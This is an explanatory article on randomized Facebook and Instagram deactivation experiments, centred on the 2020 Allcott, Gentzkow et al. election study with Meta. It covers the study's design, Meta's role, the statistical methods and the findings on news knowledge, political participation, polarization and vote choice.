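# The 2020 Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow, Nyhan and co-authors

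## Facebook deactivation experiments before the 2020 study was published

In the autumn of 2020, a team of academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid randomly chosen users to stay off one of the two platforms in the weeks before the US presidential election. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) used the experiment to study how access to the platforms affects people's political knowledge, attitudes and behavior. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow are listed first among the paper's 32 authors, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan is a co-author but not a lead author.

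In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to switch off a social media account and compare them with users who keep theirs. Allcott and Gentzkow had run a smaller one before the 2020 study was published, and so had a few other groups.

### Why researchers pay people to leave

People who spend hours on Facebook differ in many ways from people who rarely open it. If heavy users are more partisan, Facebook may have made them so, partisans may enjoy Facebook more, or something else, such as age, may drive both. These problems are usually called selection bias and omitted variables. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a paper on another Facebook experiment, identifies selection bias as a particular concern on social media, where people curate what they see.

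Deactivation experiments use random assignment to make people who leave a platform comparable to people who stay. The researchers recruit users willing to leave the platform for money, then randomly choose which of them to pay to do so. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should be similar in age, loneliness, partisanship and everything the researchers didn't measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, leaving is the likely cause.

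Payment matters because people who would quit Facebook without being paid are probably those who care least about the platform. Even so, the results apply only to people whom the payment could persuade to quit. Someone who gains an hour a day by leaving Facebook also spends that hour on something else, so the experiment measures the combined effect of both changes.

Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, and an effect of 0.2 SD would move someone from the middle to roughly the 58th percentile. Each estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If that range includes zero, the effect is not statistically significant, meaning that the researchers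 cannot rule out that leaving Facebook had no effect. They may not be able to rule out a large effect either, so a null result from a small study is often inconclusive.

*Affective polarization* is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party's side and how warmly they feel toward the other's. Researchers commonly measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" and subtracting one rating from the other. *Issue polarization* is how far people's policy opinions line up with their own party and against the other. A voter can detest the opposing party while agreeing with a fair amount of its platform, so there is no reason to expect the two kinds of polarization to move together.

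### The 2018 midterm study

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues counted 12 earlier randomized evaluations of Facebook. All but two had fewer than 300 participants, and most dealt with mood, self-esteem or body image. Only one dealt with voting. It had 197 Greeks without accounts sign up for Facebook.

Allcott, Gentzkow, Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer timed their own experiment to the US midterm elections of November 2018. They recruited through Facebook ads that offered $30 for taking part in a study of internet browsing and did not mention deactivation. About 1.9 million people saw the ads, and 2,743 were eventually offered money to deactivate.

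The offer worked like a sealed bid. Each recruit named the smallest sum they would accept to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the survey then revealed a price that the computer had already drawn. Anyone who had asked for less than the price received the full price for staying away. Since a recruit's answer could not change the price, exaggerating gained nothing. For almost everybody the price was either $102 or zero. The 61% who had asked for less than $102 therefore fell at random into two groups, 580 people with an offer of $102 to leave and 1,081 with no such offer. (The odd figure came from a pilot, in which many people had asked for exactly $100.)

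The team checked the paid group's profile pages about four times a day and found them deactivated on 90% of checks, against 2% in the comparison group. Fewer than 2% of participants failed to finish the final survey, an unusually low rate for this kind of study, so selective dropout is unlikely to have produced the results.

Compliance was still imperfect, so Allcott and colleagues estimated a *local average treatment effect*, the effect on people who stayed off the platform because they were paid to. They divided the raw difference between the groups by the difference in the share of time each group was off Facebook, which was 0.90 minus 0.02, or 0.88. For example, a month after the experiment, the paid group reported about 10.1 fewer minutes a day in the Facebook phone app than the comparison group, which becomes about 11.5 minutes when divided by 0.88.

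Deactivating Facebook freed about 60 minutes a day for participants. They spent little of it on other websites, and their time on other social media also fell, perhaps because they picked up their phones less often. They watched more television alone, spent more time alone away from screens, and saw more of their friends and family.

The table gives the main effects. The intervals follow from the estimates and their standard errors.

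| Outcome | Effect of leaving (SD) | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| News knowledge index | −0.19 | −0.27 to −0.11 |
| Overall polarization index | −0.16 | −0.24 to −0.08 |
| Issue polarization | −0.10 | −0.18 to −0.02 |
| Affective polarization (parties) | −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.02 |
| Turnout in voting records | 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.18 |
| Well-being index | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.17 |

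People who left Facebook knew less about the news. They spent eight fewer minutes a day following it, a drop of 15%, and did not make up the difference with newspapers, radio or television. The news knowledge index overstates the loss of factual knowledge because it also counts how closely people said they followed politics. When participants judged whether ten recent news stories were true, the comparison group scored 7.26 and those who left Facebook scored 0.14 points lower, or 0.12 SD. Leaving had no detectable effect on how well people identified a separate set of five false stories that had circulated widely.

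The fall in polarization attracted more interest, but the result depends a good deal on what went into the index, which combined seven measures. The largest change, −0.20 SD, was in how often people saw news that helped them understand their own party's point of view rather than the other's. This measures what people read, so taking away a major source of congenial news will shift it almost automatically. When the team left it out, the effect on the index shrank and was no longer significant at the 5% level (P = 0.09).

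Issue polarization is better evidence that people changed their minds. The team asked about nine issues, including free trade, gun laws and immigration, and scored each person by how closely their answers matched the average view in their own party. The average Democrat and the average Republican were 1.47 SD apart in the comparison group and 1.35 SD apart, about 8% less, among those who had left Facebook. Opinions moved most on racial bias in policing and on whether Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference was fair, both much in the news at the time.

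Affective polarization did not fall significantly. The estimate was negative, but the confidence interval runs from a modest drop to a very slight rise, and warmth toward President Trump barely changed. The study therefore supports the claim that a month off Facebook brought the parties' policy views slightly closer, but it does not establish that the break made people dislike each other less, which is the focus of much public worry about social media.

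For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cited an estimate that a different index of American polarization rose by 0.38 SD between 1996 and 2016. The 0.16 SD effect on their own overall index is about 42% of that rise. They rightly warned against reading this as Facebook's share of the increase. Four weeks off Facebook in one autumn cannot show the effect of the platform's whole history, and the two indices share only one measure, affective polarization toward the parties, on which the study found no significant effect.

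The team found no detectable effect on turnout. Turnout among participants who left Facebook was three percentage points higher in state voting records and three points lower in participants' own reports, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The records are more reliable, since 43% of the participants recorded as not voting said they had voted. There was also weak evidence that leaving reduced support for Republican congressional candidates (−0.07 SD, P = 0.06), but the team had labeled this a secondary outcome in advance because it expected the estimate to be too imprecise to be of interest.

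Well-being rose by 0.09 SD, mostly through greater life satisfaction and less anxiety and depression. The experiment was worth the expense because an observational study would have suggested a larger effect. In the researchers' own baseline survey, the association between Facebook use and lower well-being was about 0.23 SD, more than twice the experimental effect. The gap may exist because unhappy people use Facebook more, or because something else makes people both unhappy and more likely to use it.

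The findings may not apply to all Facebook users, because the participants were younger, better educated and more left-leaning than users in general. Just over half were under 30, compared with about a quarter of users, and only 13% were Republicans. Most outcomes came from surveys, and 35% of participants suspected that the researchers wanted to make Facebook look bad, although their results did not differ significantly from everyone else's. Each participant also left Facebook while their friends stayed, so even with a larger sample the experiment could not have measured the effects of a mass departure, which could be quite different.

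### Students in Texas, and ethnic division in Bosnia and Cyprus

Roberto Mosquera and four co-authors ran a one-week experiment at Texas A&M University in 2017. They first asked students what a week of Facebook was worth to them, then admitted only some of those who named $30 or less. Of the 1,765 people who began, 151 were randomized and completed the final survey. Half had to stay off Facebook, and the researchers checked when each account had last been active. All but three of them stayed off for the whole week.

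Participants who stayed off Facebook consumed less news and were less likely to recognize stories from politically slanted outlets. They also reported less depression and healthier habits. The midterm study found similar effects on news and mood in a very different sample, which gives some confidence in both results. But Mosquera and his co-authors did not measure polarization, and they would have been very unlikely to detect a change as small as the one found in 2018. A simple comparison of two groups of 75 people has a margin of error of about 0.3 SD in either direction.

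Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) reported the next experiment in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*. They ran it in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats had fought a war in the 1990s. They chose the week of 7 to 14 July 2019, which included the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, because people talk more about the war then. They preregistered the prediction that people off Facebook would think better of other ethnic groups, but found the opposite.

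Among people who deactivated Facebook, an index of regard for other groups fell by 0.24 SD (interval roughly −0.45 to −0.03). Ratings on a feeling thermometer fell by the same amount, while beliefs about the other groups' character traits hardly changed. News knowledge fell by 0.27 SD, partly because people off Facebook answered "unsure" more often. Anxiety fell by 0.37 SD.

Asimovic and colleagues examined whether the people participants spent time with offline could explain the negative effect. Participants who left Facebook most often reported spending the extra time with friends and family. In an ethnically uniform town, that means more time with their own ethnic group during a tense week and less contact with other groups. When the researchers split the sample by the ethnic mix of each participant's town, the negative effect appeared only in the more uniform towns. They also considered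 whether Facebook had been full of conciliatory messages that week and found that the leading news pages mostly stressed division.

The account is plausible, but the researchers devised the test after seeing the surprising result, and each half of the sample had fewer than 200 people. Attrition also weakened the experiment. Of the 556 people the team randomized, 353 finished. After learning their assignment, 92 of those asked to leave Facebook dropped out, compared with 64 of those asked to stay. The team also excluded anyone who went back to Facebook and ignored a warning, which can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. The two groups still looked similar on the traits the team had recorded.

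Three of the four researchers then repeated the design in Cyprus, another ethnically divided society, after registering their plan. In *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and Tucker (2023) did not reproduce the main effect on attitudes toward the other group, and found no detectable effect in either direction. Anxiety fell again. The link with offline surroundings and a tentative drop in news knowledge reappeared only among people who took part in 2021. The Bosnian result is therefore weak evidence that leaving Facebook generally worsens feelings between groups, but it makes it harder to assume that leaving improves them, since a person's offline circle may be narrower than their online one.

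### Questions left for a larger study

Across these settings, people who left Facebook tended to know less about current events and feel somewhat better, though the evidence that they knew less was weakest in Cyprus. Findings on hostility toward the other side were inconsistent. The 2018 estimate for affective polarization was too imprecise to distinguish a small reduction from none, and halving the width of its confidence interval would have required about four times as many people.

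All four experiments covered only Facebook, although many younger users had by then moved to Instagram. None took place during a US presidential election, when turnout is higher and campaigns spend heavily to reach voters online. Allcott and colleagues (2024) studied both platforms during the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The Facebook sample was more than ten times as large as in any earlier deactivation experiment that they knew of.

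## How the 2020 experiment was run

The team could study so many people because Meta ran part of the experiment. Its staff placed invitations in users' feeds, switched participants' accounts off and on again, and recorded who came back early. Because Meta was helping to test whether its own products harm democracy, readers need to know what it could and could not control.

### The terms with Meta

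The experiment was part of a larger project, the U.S. 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, which began in the spring of 2020. Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 other researchers. Meta, then called Facebook, had no veto over their choices. In its August 2020 announcement, the company promised not to restrict the academics' questions or conclusions (Facebook, 2020).

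Meta paid the costs, including the payments to participants, while the academics and their universities took no money for the work. Under the agreement, Meta could not block publication of any result. Allcott and Gentzkow had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text if the team disagreed.

The experiment also produced a 2025 paper on mood by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. In its appendix, Allcott and colleagues described the powers Meta kept. The company reviewed the proposed studies for legal, privacy and feasibility problems before anyone analyzed data. It could also read finished papers before publication, but only request changes that protected confidential or personal information. It requested no changes to the mood paper.

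Meta's researchers were full members of the team. The 2024 paper has 32 authors, ten of whom were employed by Meta while working on the study. Two of those ten, Winter Mason and Arjun Wilkins, wrote the paper with Allcott and Gentzkow.

The team registered its analysis plan on 22 September 2020, the day before Meta began deactivating accounts, and updated it on 3 November, the day before the main follow-up survey opened. The plan specified the outcomes, the subgroups, the estimating equation and the threshold for significance. This left little room for anyone at Meta or the universities to choose the most convenient outcomes after seeing the results.

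The paper's contribution notes list Nyhan among the 26 authors who designed the research, but not among those who carried it out, analyzed the data or wrote the text. He, Gentzkow, Stroud and Tucker are among the nine academic authors who reported a past or present financial relationship with Meta. That category covers research grants, consulting, fees, service as an outside expert and ownership of Meta stock, and the notes do not specify which applied to Nyhan.

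### "Independence by permission"

The project appointed Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism and mass communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as its independent observer, or rapporteur. He was not paid by Meta or part of the academic team, and he watched about 350 online meetings. In his assessment, published in *Science* in July 2023, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other researchers should copy the arrangement. He concluded that "independence by permission is not independent at all", according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023).

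Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, disagreed, writing in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

Wagner explained his objections in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). Some academics had wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarization, but Meta refused, which seems at odds with the promise not to restrict their questions. The academics also never held the raw data on individual users. They could have had it by becoming temporary Meta employees, but they turned that down to avoid financial ties. Instead, they checked code, watched analyses run on a shared screen and, where privacy rules allowed, reran them on de-identified data inside a secure Meta system.

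The academics also depended on Meta's researchers to tell them what data existed. One group asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted its paper, the group learned that another group in the project was using network data of a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's researchers had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

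Wagner was also uneasy about the order of publication. Meta's researchers expected the experiments to show small effects and recommended finishing those papers first, which helped produce a first round of headlines favorable to the company. He acknowledged that experiments are also quicker to analyze. The deactivation paper was not part of that first round. It came out in May 2024 and is fifth in the list in Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

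Wagner's criticism has less force against the deactivation experiment than against studies of Facebook's algorithms, because interpreting the effect of switching an account off doesn't require knowing how the feed works. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, collected the survey answers, and turnout could be checked against state records. Other researchers can apply to an archive at the University of Michigan for de-identified data and the analysis code. They still have to trust Meta's records of who used the platforms, and these safeguards don't address Meta's control over which experiments were possible.

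### Six weeks off, or one

The team ran two parallel experiments, one on Facebook and one on Instagram. From 31 August to 12 September 2020, Meta placed invitations in the feeds of randomly selected US adults who had logged in during the past month. People who clicked learned about the study and were asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts. As in the 2018 study, their answers did not affect the payment. To join, they had to be willing to deactivate for $25 a week without knowing whether they would be assigned to one week, for $25, or six weeks, for $150.

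After a baseline survey from 8 to 21 September, the team randomly assigned 27% of participants to six weeks off the platform (the Deactivation group) and 73% to one week off (the Control group). The team made the Control group larger because the long break cost six times as much per person, so an unequal split gave more precise estimates for the same money. The team randomized within 36 blocks defined by party, race, time spent on the platform and residence in a swing state, which kept the two groups similar on those traits.

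Meta switched off both groups' accounts on 23 and 24 September. It restored the Control group's accounts on 30 September and the Deactivation group's on 4 November, the day after the election. Participants could still use Messenger and WhatsApp. They could also log back in at any time, and those who did lost the payment for staying away but remained in the study. NORC ran the main follow-up survey from 4 to 18 November and another from 9 to 23 December.

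Both groups deactivated for the first week, so that week offered no comparison between them. The team included it so that everyone would go through the same process and feel part of a study about leaving social media. Otherwise, the Control group might have dropped out at a different rate from the Deactivation group, or the Deactivation group might have been more inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

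The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away, from 30 September to 3 November, rather than the effect of six weeks off compared with uninterrupted use. If a single week away changed people's views and the change lasted until November, the comparison would not show it, because it would have affected both groups.

The experiment assigned 9,566 of its 35,442 participants to the long break (5,347 Facebook users and 4,219 Instagram users). Some press reports on the mood paper implied a higher number. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025) counts Facebook users and the Control groups as Instagram quitters. An NDTV headline said 36,000 people quit social media for six weeks, although the article gave the correct share of 27%. The abstract of the 2024 paper may have contributed to the confusion, since it describes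 "randomizing a subset of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users" to six weeks off, which could be misread as meaning all of them.

### Who took part

Very few of the people who saw an invitation ended up in the study.

| Stage | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Clicked the invitation | 673,388 | 319,271 |
| Consented and were willing to leave | 52,821 | 51,955 |
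| Included in the main analysis | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Assigned to six weeks off | 5,347 | 4,219 |
| Assigned to one week off | 14,510 | 11,366 |
| Completed the November survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |

About one in 530 invited Facebook users and one in 170 invited Instagram users reached the main analysis. To be included, people had to finish the baseline survey, have a record that could be linked to Meta's data, and use the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. The last condition excluded light users, who had little to give up. Allcott and colleagues pointed out that earlier deactivation experiments had similarly steep drops in participant numbers between advertisement and randomization.

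The participants were more liberal and more engaged with civic content than users in general. Most of that imbalance arose at the first step, when people decided whether to click. Meta noticed that liberals were more likely to sign up, and in the second week of recruitment it began inviting more moderates and conservatives.

The team used weights to correct for the remaining differences. It first estimated how likely each kind of user was to take part, based on factors such as time on the platform and, for Facebook, predicted ideology and number of friends. It then gave more weight to participants from groups that were less likely to take part. For example, if moderates were half as likely to join as otherwise similar liberals, each moderate would count about twice as much. The team also adjusted the sample to match the platform's users on race, party and education, and capped the largest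 1% of weights so that a few people could not dominate the results.

Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits. For example, someone willing to give up Facebook for $25 a week may care less about it than someone of the same age, party and habits who would refuse.

The researchers supplemented what participants reported about themselves with data from other sources. They matched participants to state voting records and to public records of campaign donations, and Meta supplied data on how much each person used its platforms. For extra pay, 5,691 people in the Facebook sample and 3,822 in the Instagram sample also let the team track their devices. The tracking software recorded which apps people opened and for how long, and which websites they visited, but not what they did in those apps or on those sites.

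### From assignment to effect

Some people in the Deactivation group went back to the platform early. To correct for this, Allcott and colleagues gave each person a compliance score based on how often they used the platform during the five weeks. A day counted as use if the person logged in and saw at least five pieces of content. The score is:

compliance = (average Control use − own use) ÷ average Control use

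Control users were on the platform on about 90% of days. A user's compliance score is that average minus the user's own share of days on the platform, divided by the average. Someone who never logged in scores 1, someone who used the platform on 45% of days scores 0.5, and someone who used it as often as the average Control user scores 0. The Deactivation group used it on about 15% of days, so its average score is (0.90 − 0.15) ÷ 0.90, or about 0.83. The Control group's average score is 0 by definition, so being assigned to the long break raised compliance by about 0.83.

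As in the 2018 study, the local average treatment effect is the raw difference between the groups divided by that figure, so a raw difference of −0.05 SD would become −0.06 SD. In this experiment, it is the effect of never using the platform, rather than using it as often as the average Control user, on people who stayed off because of the $150.

The team made this correction with a regression that also applied the weights and adjusted for people's earlier answers. Among people who completed the November survey, estimated compliance was 0.87 for Facebook and 0.89 for Instagram, so the correction enlarges the raw differences by only 12 to 15%.

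The calculation assumes that the offer of $150 changed people's answers only by keeping them off the platform. The extra $125 might have affected someone's mood, but it seems less likely to have changed their opinion of the other party. The score also counts days rather than minutes, so a quick look at the feed has the same weight as an evening of scrolling. The registered plan did not specify the exact formula, but this matters little for the main conclusions. Dividing by a different number would change the size of an effect but hardly affect whether it was distinguishable from zero.

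### Sixteen tests and one threshold

The plan listed eight primary outcomes, which made 16 tests across the two platforms. A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05. But if neither platform affected anything and the 16 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant by chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

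The team therefore used Q-values, which are P-values adjusted for the number of tests. They control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the "significant" results that are false alarms. In the simplest version, the researcher ranks the P-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. The smallest of 16 has to be below about 0.003 to pass on its own. A P-value of 0.015 in third place becomes 0.015 × 16 ÷ 3, or 0.08, and fails. (The method the team used is slightly less strict, because it first estimates how many of the tests involve no real effect.)

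A result counted as significant only if its Q-value, which adjusts for multiple testing, was below the preregistered threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence intervals do not include this adjustment, so an interval can exclude zero even when the result is not significant.

### People who did not finish

In the Facebook experiment, 91% of the Deactivation group and 89% of the Control group completed the November survey. In the Instagram experiment, 88% of the Deactivation group and 86% of the Control group did. Allcott and colleagues state at one point that dropout was higher in the Deactivation groups, but the completion rates they report are higher for those groups.

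A two-point gap could distort the results if different kinds of people dropped out of each group. For example, if the Control users who skipped the survey were mostly angry partisans, the remaining Control users would be milder than the full group, which could hide a calming effect of leaving Facebook.

The team found little sign that dropouts had biased the results. People who finished the survey had similar backgrounds in both groups. In a formal test for bias, the team found no cause for concern in 15 of the 16 primary outcomes. The exception was affective polarization in the Facebook sample, where the dropouts in the two groups had differed somewhat at the start, although those who finished had not. The most direct check used outcomes from records, such as turnout, which were available even for people who never answered the survey. Including these people changed each estimate by less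 than one standard error.

The Deactivation group also tended to answer the survey earlier, perhaps because the team had asked them to complete it before reactivating their accounts. This was a problem because opinion was shifting quickly. In the two weeks after the election, belief that it had been legitimate fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats. When the team adjusted its analysis for party and response date, the main results barely changed.

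The team also calculated a worst case. It removed the highest scores from the Deactivation group until both groups had the same response rate, then did the same with the lowest scores. The resulting range excluded zero for only three of the 16 primary outcomes. The mood data show how wide such ranges can be. For Facebook, Allcott and colleagues found a raw improvement of 0.048 SD, with a worst-case range of 0.003 to 0.094. Dropout on that pattern could hide or create a very small effect, but it could not hide a large one. The missing people would also have to be the most extreme scorers in the sample, which the other checks make unlikely.

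## What the 2020 experiment found, and how it compares with the 2018 study

The effects of leaving a platform depend partly on what people do instead. Among participants who let the team track their devices, the Control group spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook phone app. Those who deactivated Facebook spent about eight more minutes a day than the Control group on other social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, two more on Instagram and one more on news apps. These increases add up to about a quarter of the Control group's Facebook time. The rest went to other apps and to activities the software could not record.

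Instagram users had less time to reallocate, since the control group spent only about 16 minutes a day in the app. Deactivation added about eight minutes a day on other social apps and almost nothing on Facebook or news apps, so more than half of the Instagram time went to other social media. For many of these participants, deactivation was closer to switching social apps than to taking a break from social media.

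In 2018, by contrast, people who left Facebook reported spending less time on other social media. Allcott and colleagues had warned them that logging in to other apps with their Facebook account would reactivate it, which may have kept some of them away from those apps. In 2020, participants could use their Facebook login elsewhere without ending the break. The 2018 figures were also people's own estimates, whereas software recorded the app times in 2020.

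Participants did not make up for the lost political news elsewhere. Control users reported getting political information about 26 times a week from sources such as television, newspapers and friends. People who left either platform reported just over one fewer time a week, a drop of about 4%, mostly because they got less from online news sites and television. One likely reason is that many people encounter these outlets through posts on Facebook and Instagram. People remember their news habits poorly, so these figures are rough.

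### The eight primary outcomes

Of the 16 tests of primary outcomes, only the two on political participation met the preregistered threshold for significance. The table gives the effect of leaving each platform, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. For some outcomes, Allcott and colleagues described only the range of effects they could rule out.

| Primary outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
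|---|---|---|
| Political participation (SD) | −0.167, significant | −0.090, significant |
| Political knowledge (SD) | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | Near zero (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| Affective polarization (SD) | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Issue polarization (SD) | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Perceived legitimacy of the election (SD) | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Trump favorability (SD) | −0.013 (−0.030 to 0.005) | Near zero (−0.014 to 0.021) |
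| Turnout (percentage points) | Within about ±1.6 | Within about ±1.6 |
| Trump vote (scale from −1 to 1) | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | Near zero (−0.012 to 0.034) |

### Less news, and perhaps less misinformation

The knowledge index averaged scores on three sets of questions, which Allcott and colleagues reproduced in the appendix to their paper on mood. For election knowledge, participants matched six policies, such as a $15 minimum wage, to Joe Biden, Donald Trump or neither. For news knowledge, they judged whether seven events had happened in the past few weeks. For fact knowledge, they rated the accuracy of 11 statements, some true and some false.

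The small overall effect of leaving Facebook combines two changes in opposite directions. News knowledge fell by a statistically significant 0.098 SD (Q < 0.01). People off Facebook were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, that Pope Francis had voiced support for same-sex civil unions, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were also more likely to believe, wrongly, that Trump had announced an end to his rallies because of COVID-19. In the Control groups, college graduates scored 0.54 SD higher than other participants, so the drop is a little under a fifth of that gap.

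Fact knowledge rose by 0.042 SD but did not meet the threshold (P = 0.012, Q = 0.132). Leaving Facebook did not change belief in any of the true statements, but it reduced belief in three false ones: that Hunter Biden's laptop proved his father had taken bribes from foreign powers, that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, and that Joe Biden was a pedophile.

Gentzkow told Dolan (2024), in *Did Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election?*, that he was surprised the study could detect any effect on belief in misinformation, because most users see little of it. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), where he is a senior fellow, also presented the effect as established in *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*. That is too strong for a result that missed the study's own threshold. The 2018 experiment doesn't support it either, because its estimate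 for recognizing false stories was −0.06 SD, in the opposite direction and not distinguishable from zero.

The three false claims that participants became less likely to believe all hurt Biden or cast doubt on the election he won. Belief in other false claims did not detectably change, including the claim that Amy Coney Barrett had said women need a man's permission to own property. If the effect is real, it may have more to do with anti-Biden stories circulating on Facebook that autumn than with misinformation in general.

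Leaving Facebook also slightly lowered people's trust in political information on Facebook, and leaving Instagram did the same for Instagram. Neither changed trust in other news sources. Allcott and colleagues suggest that time away may have made people more aware of how much poor information they had been seeing. From the end of the experiment to late December, people who had left Facebook spent 23% less time on it than the Control group, and people who had left Instagram spent 15% less time on Instagram.

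### Less political activity online, but no change in voting

The participation index counted how many of six political acts people said they had done in the past month. Leaving Facebook reduced it by 0.167 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.090 SD, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Neither participants' reports nor public records showed a significant change in how much Facebook users gave to campaigns.

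Some of this fall was inevitable, because people who have left Facebook cannot post about politics there, but the result shows that they did not move all of that activity to other sites. The survey may understate the effect, because someone who answered on 18 November was describing the past month, and the team had restored the accounts about halfway through it. The Facebook effect was larger among people who had used the platform more than the median participant before the study.

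Deactivating Facebook or Instagram had no detectable effect on turnout. The confidence intervals rule out changes of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, and state voting records also showed an effect close to zero. To make it easier for people to admit that they hadn't voted, the survey question about voting began by noting that many people cannot vote because they are unregistered, sick or short of time. Turnout had room to rise or fall, since about three quarters of the Facebook sample and 60% of the Instagram sample had voted in 2016.

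The break therefore reduced online activity, such as posting, but did not reduce voter turnout, at least in this election.

### Little change in polarization

The affective polarization index combined three gaps between people's views of their own party and the other: warmth toward each party's supporters, warmth toward its candidates, and how smart they thought its supporters were. Leaving Facebook reduced the index by an estimated 0.031 SD (P = 0.049, Q = 0.189) and leaving Instagram by 0.030 SD (P = 0.074, Q = 0.190). Neither result is significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The Facebook estimate is also the one that failed the team's test for dropout bias.

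Even if the effect is real, it is small. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has risen by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. The estimated reduction from deactivating Facebook equals about a year and a half of that growth, and the largest reduction within the confidence interval equals about three years. That would still be a notable change from five extra weeks away from Facebook, but the data are compatible with no effect.

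The issue polarization index covered eight subjects, including refugees, Obamacare, mask requirements, police funding and a ban on Chinese-owned apps. Neither platform showed a statistically significant effect, and the samples were large enough for the confidence intervals to rule out effects of 0.04 SD or more in either direction, so any average change was very small.

The overall index of issue polarization barely changed, but opposite changes among Democrats and Republicans may have cancelled out. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats, while the estimated decrease among strong Republicans was not statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues suggest that both groups may have moved toward Democratic positions, which would push Democrats further from Republican views and bring Republicans closer to Democratic ones. The evidence for this is weak because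 it comes from a subgroup comparison and only one of the two changes was significant.

### Confidence in the election

The team measured perceived legitimacy by asking how well the United States met six standards, such as holding elections without fraud and giving all adult citizens an equal opportunity to vote. Leaving either platform had almost no effect on the index combining these answers. It also did not significantly change answers to the question about fraud, the one most relevant to Trump's claims, in November or December.

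This is slightly at odds with the finding that people off Facebook were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots were cast. But the two questions differ, since someone can reject that extreme claim and still think elections involve some fraud. The difference in belief about the ballots may also be due to chance, because the team examined many individual questions.

However, leaving Facebook increased perceived legitimacy among people whose Facebook use was above the median before the study. Leaving either platform also seemed to increase it among Republicans, but that difference disappeared once the team accounted for when people answered the survey.

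The 2020 experiment did not test how Facebook affected confidence in the election after the vote, because both groups had their accounts back by the time the "Stop the Steal" movement was spreading its claims.

### Did Facebook help Trump?

The vote-choice result attracted the most attention, although it fell just short of significance. The team scored each participant as 1 for a Trump vote, −1 for a Biden vote and 0 for not voting or choosing someone else. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by an estimated 0.026 (P = 0.015, Q = 0.076).

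Someone who switches from Trump to Biden moves two points, from 1 to −1, so the estimated change of 0.026 points would result if 1.3% of all participants switched. It would also result if 2.6% of all participants stayed home instead of voting for Trump, because each of them would move only one point, from 1 to 0.

Allcott and colleagues instead describe the estimate as equivalent to 1.3% "of Trump voters" switching or 2.6% of them not voting. That does not fit their figures. If half of all participants voted for Trump and half for Biden, and 1.3% of the Trump voters switched, the average score would fall by 2 × 0.013 × 0.5 = 0.013, half the estimate. Trump's share of the two-party vote would fall by 0.65 percentage points, but the team's estimate is 1.16 points. If 1.3% of all participants switched, his share would fall by 1.3 points, which is much closer. The mismatch is probably larger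 in the actual sample, since only a third of the Facebook participants were Republicans before weighting.

In an email to Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, Gentzkow correctly said that the estimate would result if 1% of voters switched from Trump to Biden.

The Deactivation group had 5,347 people, and 1.3% of them is about 70 people spread across the country, so the experiment itself could not have changed the result of the election. A similar effect among Facebook users in general would matter far more. Gentzkow told SIEPR that the effect, if real, was "big enough that it could impact the outcome of a close election", but that people should treat it with some skepticism.

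Some evidence suggests that the effect is real. About 20% of people in the Facebook and Instagram Control groups reported a vote that differed from their plan in September, so some people's choices could still be influenced. Several other estimates also pointed away from Trump and the Republicans, including those for Trump favorability, positions on issues and votes in state-level elections. None of these was significant, and they aren't independent confirmation, because they come from the same people and tend to move together. The 2018 study's weak evidence of lower support for Republican candidates is more useful because it came from a different sample.

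Dropout is unlikely to explain the result, because the Trump vote on Facebook and participation on each platform were the three outcomes whose worst-case range excluded zero. But this doesn't make it less likely that the result was due to chance.

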